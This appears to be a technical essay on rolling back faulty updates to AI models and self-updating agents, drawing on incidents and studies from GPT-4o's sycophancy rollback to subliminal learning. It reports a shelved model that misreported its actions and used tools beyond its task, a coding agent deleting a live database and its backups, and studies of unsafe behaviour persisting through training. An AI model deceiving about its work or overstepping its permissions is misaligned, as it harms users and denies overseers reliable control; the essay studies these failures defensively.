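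This case is close to a misspecified objective. An automatic gate that weighted speed and intelligence in the same proportions would have accepted the change, and it could have kept accepting updates that reduced intelligence for the sake of speed. Because people had made the choice once, by hand, they could correct it by changing one setting.

The reasoning bug, by contrast, seems to have been an ordinary bug, because the change probably failed at its own aim. Anthropic meant to reduce the computing needed to resume idle sessions. Instead, the change repeatedly cleared the model's reasoning, which prevented the system from reusing text it had already processed. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner, and the change probably increased computing use overall.

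A code review could have caught Anthropic's bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic later gave the model the faulty code and the related repositories, although Opus 4.6 did not. OpenAI's thumbs-up reward had no comparable coding error. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the reward worked as intended but favoured the wrong answers.

Complaints alone would not have separated these causes. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first the decline was hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

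### GPT-6.1 Astra: a rejection before release

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) describes the model as intended for ChatGPT and Codex in October. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. Because the public never received the model, this was a rejection rather than a rollback.

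Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. GPT-6.1 Astra did not follow instructions closely enough and was more deceptive, including about what it had and had not done. It also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission.

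OpenAI might not have stopped such a model in April 2025. The safety tests that could block a release then dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to prevent a launch. After withdrawing HH, it promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use it. The GPT-4o rollback probably contributed to this stricter requirement, but models had also become much more capable, which justified stricter tests anyway.

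The shelving is weaker evidence about the reward. Training produced a model that misreported its actions, but Jain's reported remarks do not explain why. If the reward depended on the model's own account of its work, a false report of success might have earned a high reward. OpenAI could investigate this as it did the goblins, by comparing the rewards for honest and dishonest reports on the same tasks.

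A gate can also lead to a repair before release, in which case a list of released versions would show neither the fault nor the repair. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) found that an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening when its separate safety filters were switched off, though every variant refused with the full safeguards on. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test without filters, and released the model on 17 November.

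### The cases compared

| Case | What the gate showed | Outside evidence | Time until the company acted | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Good offline tests; users in the A/B test preferred it | Testers' unease before release, then public complaints | 2 days after full release; rollback began on the third | Restored the March version; planned to revise the use of feedback and add sycophancy tests |
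| Composer's broken tool calls | Not reported; training discarded the examples | Not reported | Not reported | Counted broken calls as negative examples |
| Composer's clarifying questions | Not reported | Monitoring showed less editing | Not reported | Modified the reward |
| Goblins, from GPT-5.1 | No test pointed to the change responsible | Complaints, employees' reports and word counts | About 4 months from the first count to withdrawing the personality | Withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data |
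| Claude Code's reasoning effort | Slightly less intelligence, much shorter waits | Users preferred more intelligence | 34 days | Restored high effort |
| Claude Code's reasoning bug | Passed code reviews and automated tests | Reports of forgetfulness and fast-draining usage limits | 15 days | Fixed the code |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and actions beyond its task | None from the public | Before release | Shelved the model |

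## Does returning to an earlier version end the fault?

On 1 August 2012, engineers at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, tried to stop a trading fault by removing new code, but this made the fault worse. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight had eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. All eight still held the code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth.

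The seven updated servers handled flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, an old feature that had originally stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted the shares without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

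Meanwhile, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers kept receiving flagged orders, which now started Power Peg there too. If the eight servers shared the orders equally, the rollback raised the share of orders reaching faulty code from one in eight to all.

The old code had caused no such trouble for years because nothing was switching Power Peg on. The rollback restored the code but not the conditions that had made it harmless. Knight could have copied the new code to the eighth server, stopped setting the flag or disconnected the system from the market. The SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Someone reading a change history that recorded only a release, a loss and a rollback would suspect the new code, which had worked on every server that had it.

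### When the old version cannot read the new data

An earlier version can also fail because a later one has changed the data they share. Suppose version 12 of a support agent stores each customer's refund limit in dollars, and version 13 stores it in cents. Version 13 saves a $50 limit as 5000. If developers return to version 12, it will read that entry as $5,000. This is worse than a crash because it may go unnoticed.

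Developers can avoid this by splitting the change into two releases:

1. The first release can read both formats but still writes the old one. Developers wait until every copy of the agent is running it.
2. The second release starts writing the new format, with a label that distinguishes it from the old.

If the first release goes wrong, developers can return to version 12, because nobody has written any data in the new format yet. If the second goes wrong, they can return to the first, which can read everything in memory, but they can't safely return to version 12 unless they convert the data back. They should also wait before removing support for the old format. Removing a database field too early caused Google's payments outage in 2022.

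An agent that updates itself five times a day could go through dozens of versions between a format change and the discovery of a fault. Its log should record the oldest version that can read the data each new version writes. Notes in ordinary language are harder to label. If version 13 adds a quick-refund tool and writes a note recommending it, version 12 can read the note but doesn't have the tool.

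### Faults that keep themselves going

Even a fully compatible rollback may not end a fault. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, describe outages that continue after engineers remove whatever started them. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, illustrate the danger with a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache of recent answers handles 90% of requests, so the whole service can handle 3,000 a second.

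Now suppose that a faulty update empties the cache. All 3,000 requests a second reach the database, which is ten times what it can handle, and they time out. Engineers roll back the update, but the cache is still empty. It can refill only from successful answers, and there are hardly any. If the cache can answer a fraction h of requests, the most traffic the service can handle is

300 / (1 − h)

The system can handle 300 requests a second with an empty cache, 600 when the cache answers half of them, and 3,000 when it answers 90%. Engineers have to turn away most users at first, then let them back as the cache fills.

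Retries can have the same effect. If programs try each failed request two more times, an overload can triple the work. In Huang and colleagues' model, a service always recovers by itself if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which its work can multiply. With a capacity of 300 requests a second and up to two retries, that limit is 100. A service with a normal load of 140 could face 420 during an outage, so requests would keep failing and programs would keep retrying them. Allowing only one retry would raise the limit to 150, and the same service would recover by itself.

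Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 failures of this kind. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty releases or settings, or older hidden bugs. Public reports over-represent severe outages and often omit details, so these figures are a poor guide to how common the problem is. The problem does matter, since at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were metastable.

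Engineers often start by undoing the trigger, probably because they think it is the root cause. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues' view that the root cause is the loop that sustains the failure. He thinks they overstate how new the idea is, because control engineers and people in health care already knew of similar problems.

A self-updating agent could develop such a loop in its memory. Suppose an update breaks the billing tool and the agent writes itself a note: "The billing tool is unreliable, so avoid it." Developers roll back the update and the tool works again, but the agent reads its note and never tries the tool, so it never gets evidence that the note is out of date. The rollback doesn't help customers with billing questions until someone deletes the note or makes the agent test the tool.

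### Old scores under new rules

Systems that keep an archive of earlier versions need a way to choose which one to return to. Choosing the version with the best recorded score can be a mistake if the rules have changed since that version was tested.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that needed permission for their actions. The usual aim was to make a program run more efficiently without breaking any permission rule. The researchers called a program unsafe if it acted without authorisation. To count as fully correct, it also had to complete all the permitted work, so a program could not pass by refusing every request.

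One kind of edit saved money by remembering permission. The original program made a full permission check, at a cost of 12 units, before every action. The edited program made one full check, saved the answer and then asked only whether the permission token's version number had changed, which cost one unit. The action itself also cost one unit. For ten actions with the same token, the costs were:

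- original program: 10 × (12 + 1) = 130 units
- edited program: (12 + 1 + 1) + 9 × (1 + 1) = 32 units

The edited program passed all the tests and was an improvement at the time. The service later introduced delegated permission, which let a token depend on a grant held by someone else. Revoking that grant cancelled the permission without changing the token's version number. The original program stopped because it checked permission every time, but the edited program kept acting.

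Zhang and colleagues tested what an archive would do next, using parts of the DGM and of OpenEvolve, an open-source system that also evolves programs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the editing. The researchers introduced either delegated permission or a similar new rule after the eighth edit. They then compared histories that went on using recorded scores with copies in which they rescored every stored program at the 20th edit. After 60 edits, the results for the 48 histories were:

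| Scores used to choose a program | Unsafe on original tests | Fully correct on original tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

The "original tests" here already included the new rule. Using recorded scores, the system still selected the same 22 unsafe programs after 100 edits, although each archive contained a correct alternative. In one DGM history, a program from the third edit had a recorded score of 0.108 but scored zero under the new rule. Correct programs from the ninth and 13th edits were already in the archive. Refreshing the scores immediately made the system switch to the program from the 13th edit, before the model had written any new code. Without the refresh, a reader would have seen one version stay at the top for almost 100 edits and might have thought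 it was the most dependable.

All 22 unsafe programs came from histories in which GPT-5.6 Sol was the editor. But old scores also preserved unsafe programs when Sonnet was the editor, in 12 of 24 histories on a separate task built around Casbin, a real access-control library.

Refreshed scores can miss faults that the tests behind them don't cover. The independent tests combined events in ways that the original tests had not. One program that passed the original tests saved a separate answer for each request but kept only one version number for all of them. After a change in permissions, checking request A updated that number, which made the old answer for request B look current, and the program acted on B without permission.

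Engineers often roll back to the last version known to be good. In another experiment with 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues checked how well that would have worked when the rule changed:

| Program | Unsafe | Fully correct | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one already running | 22 | 29 | 21 |
| The latest to have passed all the old tests | 20 | 37 | 15 |
| The original | 0 | 72 | 0 |

Returning to the last known good version would barely have reduced the number of unsafe programs. The original did so well because it happened not to rely on anything the new rule changed, but older versions are not always safer. When the researchers added a receipt requirement, every stored program failed, including the original, and the system had nothing safe to run until a model wrote a repair.

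### What runs and what gets edited

A keep-or-reset loop keeps its current version when a proposal fails. This is sensible if the current version works, but if that version has also failed the tests, the loop has detected the fault and left the faulty version running.

Zhang and colleagues asked both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to propose two repairs for each of 42 failed programs. In 14 of the 84 model-program pairs, both repairs failed. Falling back to the original program restored safety in all 14, while keeping the current one restored it in none. This is unsurprising, because the researchers knew that the original was correct. The more useful finding is that both repairs failed in one case in six, even with capable models.

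Weaker models can get stuck for much longer. In a set of runs that began with correct programs, the researchers counted 346 times that an unsafe program was selected to run after full testing began. Each time, the tests had rejected that program and both proposed replacements, and the same code kept running. Qwen3 Coder was the editor in 345 of the 346 cases. An ordinary log of these runs would show repeated rejections and might look like evidence of a strict gate.

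The remedy is to make two decisions separately: which version runs now, and which version the model edits next. The researchers applied current tests to one decision, the other or both, again in 72 histories:

| Tests for the version to edit | Tests for the version to run | Unsafe programs running at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 |
| Current | Old | 22 |
| Old | Current | 0 |
| Current | Current | 0 |

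These counts come from the tests the system itself used. On independent tests, two programs were unsafe when only the version to run had passed current tests, and none were unsafe when both versions had passed. Checking the version to run therefore provided nearly all the benefit.

Repairs came faster when models edited the original program instead of the failed one. The three models that had produced the 42 failed programs spent six rounds on repairs. Editing the failed program left 14 still unsafe, while editing the original left one. The original may have been an easier starting point because it had no faulty shortcut to find and remove. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet, at most one of the 42 programs remained unsafe whichever version they edited.

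Developers can run an older version while a model continues to repair the newer one, and they can still keep some of the improvements. Over 288 runs, a system that began with partial tests and always edited its latest program cut running costs by 60.9%, but 95 of its final programs were incorrect. A system that could roll back to any stored program that passed the current tests cut them by 43.5%, and all 288 of its final programs were correct.

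Those savings don't account for testing. If each version handled only one batch of work, testing used more resources than the more efficient programs saved. With 100 batches per version, the total was about 65% of what the original program would have used. Checked rollbacks may take a lot of resources for a system that replaces itself every few hours and has few users.

These were small programs, and the researchers supplied the rules, a correct original and reliable tests. When they tested agents in simulated airline and retail conversations, they found no clear change in unauthorised actions as the agents evolved. The experiments show how a bad selection rule can preserve a fault, but not how often this happens in deployed agents.

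### Saving what an undo will need

The programs in that study were self-contained, so switching versions was easy. But an agent may change its own live harness and later need to undo one change while keeping the others. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 600 tasks that required changes to a simulated harness. The model made a useful change in 478 tasks, but in 197 of those (41%) the undo steps failed the researchers' check.

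Their simplest example is a timeout setting that the agent changes from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the harness contains only the new value, so before making the change the agent has to save the fact that the setting existed and that its value was 30. The undo step can then restore 30. If the setting did not exist before the change, the undo step must delete it.

An agent might write an undo step that always sets the timeout to 30. This would work in the harness where the agent wrote it but not in one where the timeout had been 45. Sah and colleagues therefore tested each undo in 50 simulated starting states. It had to succeed in all ten used to give the model feedback and in at least 19 out of 20 in each of two other groups.

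Simple settings like the timeout caused none of the 197 failures. The largest group, 75, came from changes to middleware, the chain of steps that each request passes through. The order of the steps matters. If an agent moves a spending check from before a payment to after it, and an undo restores the check in the wrong place, the check will not prevent overspending.

The model could not undo many of these changes because its operations covered only settings, prompts, tools and the routing of requests. The researchers wrote a separate program that built undo steps by fixed rules, using information the model did not have. With the same operations, this program could recover only 48 of the 197 cases. The researchers then added operations for restoring items to their place in a list, for files, network connections and event listeners (code that runs when something happens), and for undoing several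 changes in reverse order. With these additions, the program recovered 191. Its fixed rules failed on the other six, which may still be recoverable.

Given up to four attempts and general feedback, gpt-oss-120b itself recovered 180 cases with the richer operations and none with the basic ones. More attempts with the basic operations would not have helped in most of these cases, because the model had no way to express the right undo. Even with the richer operations, Qwen3.8-27B recovered only 18 of 48 cases that needed them.

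A simpler method did better still. In a second experiment, the researchers made one change, followed it with another legitimate change, and then tried to undo only the first. The table gives successes out of 300:

| Method | Second change in a different part of the harness | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a saved copy of the whole harness | 0 | 0 |
| Restore saved copies of only the values that the first change touched | 300 | 159 |
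| EvoUndo | 243 | 131 |

Restoring the whole harness always failed because it also erased the second change. EvoUndo never succeeded where restoring only the touched values failed. Developers should probably start by saving those values, and generate special undo steps only for anything they cannot copy and restore, such as an open network connection. The experiment did not test whether EvoUndo has an advantage in those cases. It simulated all these states in memory, with no outside services, so restoring one perfectly does not show whether emails or payments that have already left the system can be undone.

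### Choosing and checking a rollback target

Knight's experience is a reason to be careful with Google's advice to roll back before diagnosing a fault, but a lengthy test in the middle of an outage would also do harm. Developers can avoid most of the conflict by choosing a fallback in advance and retesting it whenever the rules, the data format or a connected service changes. When something goes wrong, they can then work through these steps:

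1. Limit the damage by reducing traffic or suspending the risky action. At Knight, this would have meant disconnecting from the market.
2. Rule out versions that cannot read the current data.
3. Test the fallback on a copy of the current system, under current rules. Include a test that reproduces the fault, since an older version may share it, as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored did. If the fallback fails, try other versions.
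4. Restore the version that passes, along with any settings and memory it needs, and confirm that every machine is running it. A second technician checking Knight's eight servers could have noticed the one without the new code.
5. Check that the fault has actually stopped, using the evidence that first revealed it. Look for anything that could keep it going, such as retries, an empty cache or notes in memory.
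6. If no version passes, pause the affected function while the model works on a repair in a separate copy.

Pausing has drawbacks too. A support agent can pass its tickets to human staff, but some services have no substitute, so their developers need to prepare a reduced mode that is safe to run. The pause may be short. In the experiment where a new receipt requirement made every stored program fail, one round of editing produced a working repair in 23 of 24 histories, and a second round produced one in the remaining history.

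Without the fifth step, a rollback history can point to the wrong change as the cause of a fault. Suppose that update A overloads a service and retries keep the overload going. Engineers roll back A, see no improvement, and then roll back B and C. Traffic happens to fall that evening, and the service recovers a few minutes after C's removal. The log now contains three rollbacks for one fault. C appears to have caused it, and A appears harmless, so the agent may propose A again. If these were the only rollbacks among 100 accepted changes, the apparent failure rate would be 3% when the true rate was 1%.

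Readers can also mistake an unchecked rollback for evidence about the objective. In the billing example, the agent keeps avoiding the tool after developers restore the old code, so a reader might conclude that customers or tasks had changed. Running the old version with a copy of its memory from before the update would show that the note caused the avoidance.

If somebody notices the agent avoiding the billing tool a month later, the behaviour may have returned through different code, which is one sign of a misspecified objective, or it may never have stopped. To tell which, a reader needs a measurement taken soon after the rollback that shows whether the agent had started using the tool again.

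## What remains after a rollback once effects have left the system?

The agent's note about the broken billing tool stayed in its memory, where developers could find and delete it. They can't do the same with a refund that has reached a customer's bank, or with advice the customer has already followed. Computer scientists studied such effects long before AI agents existed, mostly in programs that crashed halfway through a job.

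### Output that nobody can take back

Programs that exchange messages can each save their state periodically and return to the last saved state after a crash. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, point out that this does not undo their effects on the outside world. A printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has paid out. Before sending anything out, the system must therefore make sure it could recover the state it is sending from, whatever fails next. Researchers call this the output commit problem. A cash machine can deal with it by recording each withdrawal in crash-proof storage before releasing the notes.

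Rollback recovery helps a self-updating agent much less than it helps the programs Elnozahy and colleagues survey, which fail by stopping. An agent with a faulty update keeps running, and it acts from the state developers want to remove. If it issues a wrong refund, developers can use a reliable record to find out whom to contact, but rolling back the agent does not return the money.

One program's rollback can also force others back. If a program returns to a moment before it sent a message, the receiver has a message that, as far as the restored sender is concerned, never existed. To make the two consistent, the receiver must go back as well. The survey illustrates this with three programs, P0, P1 and P2, that save their states without coordinating. With invented times, the sequence could be:

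1. P2 crashes at 11:30 and returns to its last saved state, from 11:00. This cancels a message it sent to P1 at 11:10.
2. P1 needs a state from before 11:10, and its latest is from 10:40. Going back cancels a message it sent to P0 at 10:50.
3. P0 returns to 10:20, which cancels a message it sent to P2 at 10:30.
4. P2 has to go back a second time, to 10:00.

Nothing was wrong with P0 or P1. If the three programs had exchanged messages in this pattern since they started, the rollbacks would continue to the beginning and they would lose all their work, which is known as the domino effect. Programs can avoid it by saving their states at coordinated moments, or by logging every message so they can replay what happened after the last save. Replay suits a crash, where the aim is to reproduce the same result. After a faulty update, developers want P2's message to be different, so P1 can't simply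 replay the old one.

When agents pass notes or results to each other, rolling one back may mean rolling back the others that relied on its messages. Rolling them all back is rarely worth it, and developers may do better to leave a recipient running and send it a correction. This works only if somebody can tell what the recipient did because of the original message.

### Compensating actions

Databases have a well-established alternative to rolling everything back. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long job into a series of short transactions, called a saga, and letting other jobs run in between. If a saga cannot finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done.

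Suppose a support agent wrongly closes a customer's account. It cancels the subscription, refunds $50 and sends a confirmation. To compensate, the company can restart the subscription, ask for the money back and send an apology. Only the subscription returns to roughly its earlier state. The customer may have spent the refund and signed up with a competitor, and the company cannot unsend the confirmation.

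A compensating action is a new action, so it can go wrong too. If the program that reclaims refunds crashes and restarts, it could charge some customers twice, unless each claim has a number that the payment system accepts only once. The agent also has to save the amount and recipient when it issues a refund, much as it must save an old setting before changing its harness.

### What people see after an undo

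*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server whose operators can undo their own mistakes. The operator rewinds the whole server to a time before the fault, repairs the fault and replays everything users have done since. The log records what users meant to do, such as "delete this message", rather than what the faulty server did in response. Mail that a misconfigured server rejected can therefore be delivered correctly during the replay.

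People have already seen the first version of events, so a repaired spam filter might remove a message that somebody has read. The server keeps a fingerprint of what each user saw, compares it with the replayed version, and puts an explanation in the mailbox if something has changed or vanished. It ignores changes that nobody could have noticed, since most of these are the improvements the repair was meant to make.

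People also act on what they see. If a user deleted a message after reading it, and the repair changes its text, the deletion may no longer make sense. Brown and Patterson's server then cancels the deletion, notifies the user and leaves the choice to them. The server also delays the final failure notice for rejected mail, typically by four hours, so that an operator has time to fix the fault. Once the sender has received that notice, the server will not deliver the message on replay, because the sender may have done something else in the meantime.

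A company could treat a faulty support agent in much the same way. The invented one-hour ticket rule lasted 19 days, or 38,000 tickets at 2,000 a day. Developers could run those tickets through the repaired agent and write only to customers whose outcome would have been different. They would have to compare decisions, such as whether the agent closed the ticket or how much it refunded, rather than fingerprints of the replies, because a language model may word the same answer differently each time.

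### When the fault blocks its own cure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and reversed it at 05:27, only 78 minutes later. Computers that connected after the reversal were safe. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the file affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines.

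Many of the computers that needed the good file crashed again before they could download it. In *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), CrowdStrike advised restarting them, preferably on a wired connection, to give them a better chance of getting the file in time. If that failed, somebody had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand, and encrypted machines could also need a recovery key. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% as many Windows sensors were online by 29 July as before the update. That recovery took ten days, although a change log would show a fault that lasted 78 minutes.

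An agent that downloads its own updates could end up in the same position if an update broke its downloader. Its developers need a way to restore it that does not depend on the agent working.

A bug in CrowdStrike's checking program let the bad file through, and the company says it trusted the file partly because four earlier releases of the same kind had gone well. By the calculation used earlier for clean records, four clean releases rule out only a failure rate above 53%, with 95% confidence. CrowdStrike has since promised canaries, staggered releases and tests of the rollback itself.

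### Deleted data

An agent can do permanent damage without any faulty update. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent did this with one API call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the same call wiped the volume-level backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

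Returning the agent to any earlier version would not have restored PocketOS's deleted database. The data was recovered from a separate set of disaster backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive speaking to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Crane wants providers to require confirmation before running destructive commands, in a form that an agent cannot complete by itself. The disaster backups gave similar protection because the agent's call could not delete them.

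The first accounts of an incident can also remain on record after they are out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written summary, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

### Code, copied notes and released weights

A coding agent's output becomes part of other people's programs. If a faulty version wrote insecure login code for three days, rolling the agent back doesn't fix those programs. Their owners may have built other features on top of the code, so removing it could break software that now works. A rollback also doesn't undo what people did because of an agent's decisions. If an agent wrongly refused someone a loan, that person may have sold a car to raise the money.

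Agents can also copy notes and skills from one another. If one agent has a bad note, and every agent that has it passes it to two more each day, 27 agents have it after three days. Deleting it from the first agent leaves it in the other 26. If the agents reword the note as they pass it along, searching for the original text will not find every copy. Nobody appears to have measured how often such notes spread in deployed systems.

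Released weights are even harder to recall. A developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected model with a warning, but cannot make people delete the copies they have or the models they have built from them.

### Outputs that train other models

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They trained a "student" model on the rest, and the student often came to prefer owls too. They concluded that, with numbers, this works only if both models start from the same base model.

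Successive versions in a lineage usually meet that condition, because each one starts from the previous one. Faulty behaviour could therefore survive in training data that look harmless.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found that a dangerous habit can pass from one model to another even when the training data is filtered to remove signs of it. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for harmless jobs such as listing files. They removed every plan that contained a word related to deletion or named a destructive tool. On ambiguous tasks, student models trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across the three training runs. The filter kept only 64 to 245 of the 400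 plans in each run, and Dang and colleagues warn that filtering can itself create a pattern across the remaining plans that no single plan would reveal.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. They found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and that it was weak if the add-on was very small or very large. Feng and colleagues, however, found that the smallest add-on had the strongest effect when they tuned the learning rate separately for each size. With 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights.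 Full training needed far more data to pass on the preference, but a company that trains on billions of tokens could have enough.

Nief and colleagues' evidence of fragility also suggests that developers could miss an inherited trait if they audit a model under different standing instructions from those used in its training. In one comparison, a student model mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with its training instructions and 12.9% of the time without them.

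The condition that teacher and student share a base model now looks like a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models and counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every comparison student. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students met this test, and the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% met it, and the median increase was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found traces of a shared signal between two variants of one model, though weaker than within a single variant. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on its teacher's answers to ordinary requests picked up some of the teacher's skill at counting letters. Its accuracy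 rose by 32.5 points in the stronger of two setups, but a student from a different model family gained almost nothing.

None of these experiments followed a chain of updates after a rollback. The researchers mostly installed a strong trait in a teacher model deliberately and trained the student on that teacher's output alone, whereas a real update mixes data from many sources. Cursor also trains on rewards, which differs from imitating a teacher. The risk to a real lineage is plausible, but nobody knows how large it is.

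### Fourteen updates later

Suppose a system retrains its weights every five hours, like Cursor's at its fastest, and somebody notices a harm three days after a faulty update. Since 72/5 = 14.4, the system has released 14 more updates by then. If each one trains on the previous ten hours of use, the history looks like this:

| Hour | Event | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Faulty version goes into use | |
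| 5 | First later update | Half from the faulty version, half from the version before it |
| 10 | Second later update | Half from the faulty version, half from the first later update |
| 15 to 70 | Third to 14th later updates | All from versions descended from the faulty one |
| 72 | Somebody notices the harm | |

Only two of the 14 updates trained directly on the faulty version's data, but all 14 inherited its weights. If each round of training removed a tenth of the fault, 23% of it would remain after 14 rounds. If the reward favoured the fault and each round strengthened it by 5%, the fault would almost double over the same period.

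The safest course is to return to the last checkpoint before hour 0 and discard all 14 updates. Developers would then have to keep the data from all 72 hours out of later training until they had checked it. Removing only the faulty version's data would cover five of those hours and leave in the data from the other 67.

Changes to the harness are text, so developers may be able to keep some of them. They should undo or retest a later change if any of these applies:

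- It used the faulty version's output. For example, the agent may have written a new skill based on tickets it had handled badly.
- It passed the gate because the fault had lowered the standard. If the fault cut the score from 80 to 74, a later change that scored 77 looked like an improvement, though it was worse than the version before the fault.
- It worked around the fault. If the faulty version lost every second request, a later change may send each request twice, which will cause duplicates once the fault has gone.

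Developers can reapply the remaining changes to the old version and test the combination. A log that records only the order of the changes is not enough to decide which ones to reapply, because it does not show which data and baseline each change used.

### People who have adapted

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested, and Fortune (2026) reports that within days Altman said paying customers could keep GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred the older model's warmth.

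A rollback takes away a version that people have learned to use, as the replacement of GPT-4o by a newer model did. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest against that replacement. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 27% expressed a personal attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts that used a protest hashtag, so they show why some people objected but not how many users felt the same way. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from a longer period and concluded that a new version can succeed an old one technically without replacing it for its users.

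This probably gets worse the longer a model is in use. OpenAI began rolling back HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, three days after its full release. Wu calculates that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and the figure understates demand if most users could not choose it.

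Complaints after a withdrawal are poor evidence that the old version had the right objective. Some people had lost a tool that suited their work. Others may have been attached to the eager approval that OpenAI had been trying to reduce. Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. A company that treated every complaint as a sign of a bad rollback could restore the behaviour it had meant to remove.

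### Delaying, tracking and compensating

The simplest protection is to hold irreversible actions for a while before carrying them out. Suppose that the time until somebody notices a fault follows an exponential distribution with an average of three days. The chance of noticing it before a held action goes out is 1 − e^(−h/72), where h is the delay in hours:

| Delay | Chance of noticing the fault in time |
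|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5% |
| 1 day | 28% |
| 3 days | 63% |
| 1 week | 90% |

The four-hour delay that Brown and Patterson chose for email would do little against slow faults. It would do even less if people notice faults only when harmed by them. A refund that the company is still holding causes no complaint, so somebody has to review the held actions.

Developers can avoid much of the waiting by making actions reversible. If an agent moves files to a 30-day archive instead of deleting them, it can finish its task at once, and a separate process can delete the files later. Emails and payments can't be archived this way, and a delay makes more sense for large payments than for ordinary replies.

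A delay could also protect training. If developers held all new data for three days, they would discover the fault in the example before any update trained on the faulty version's data. But each update would then learn from data produced by a version about 14 releases old, and Cursor uses fresh data to avoid pushing a behaviour too far. Later updates would also still inherit the faulty weights.

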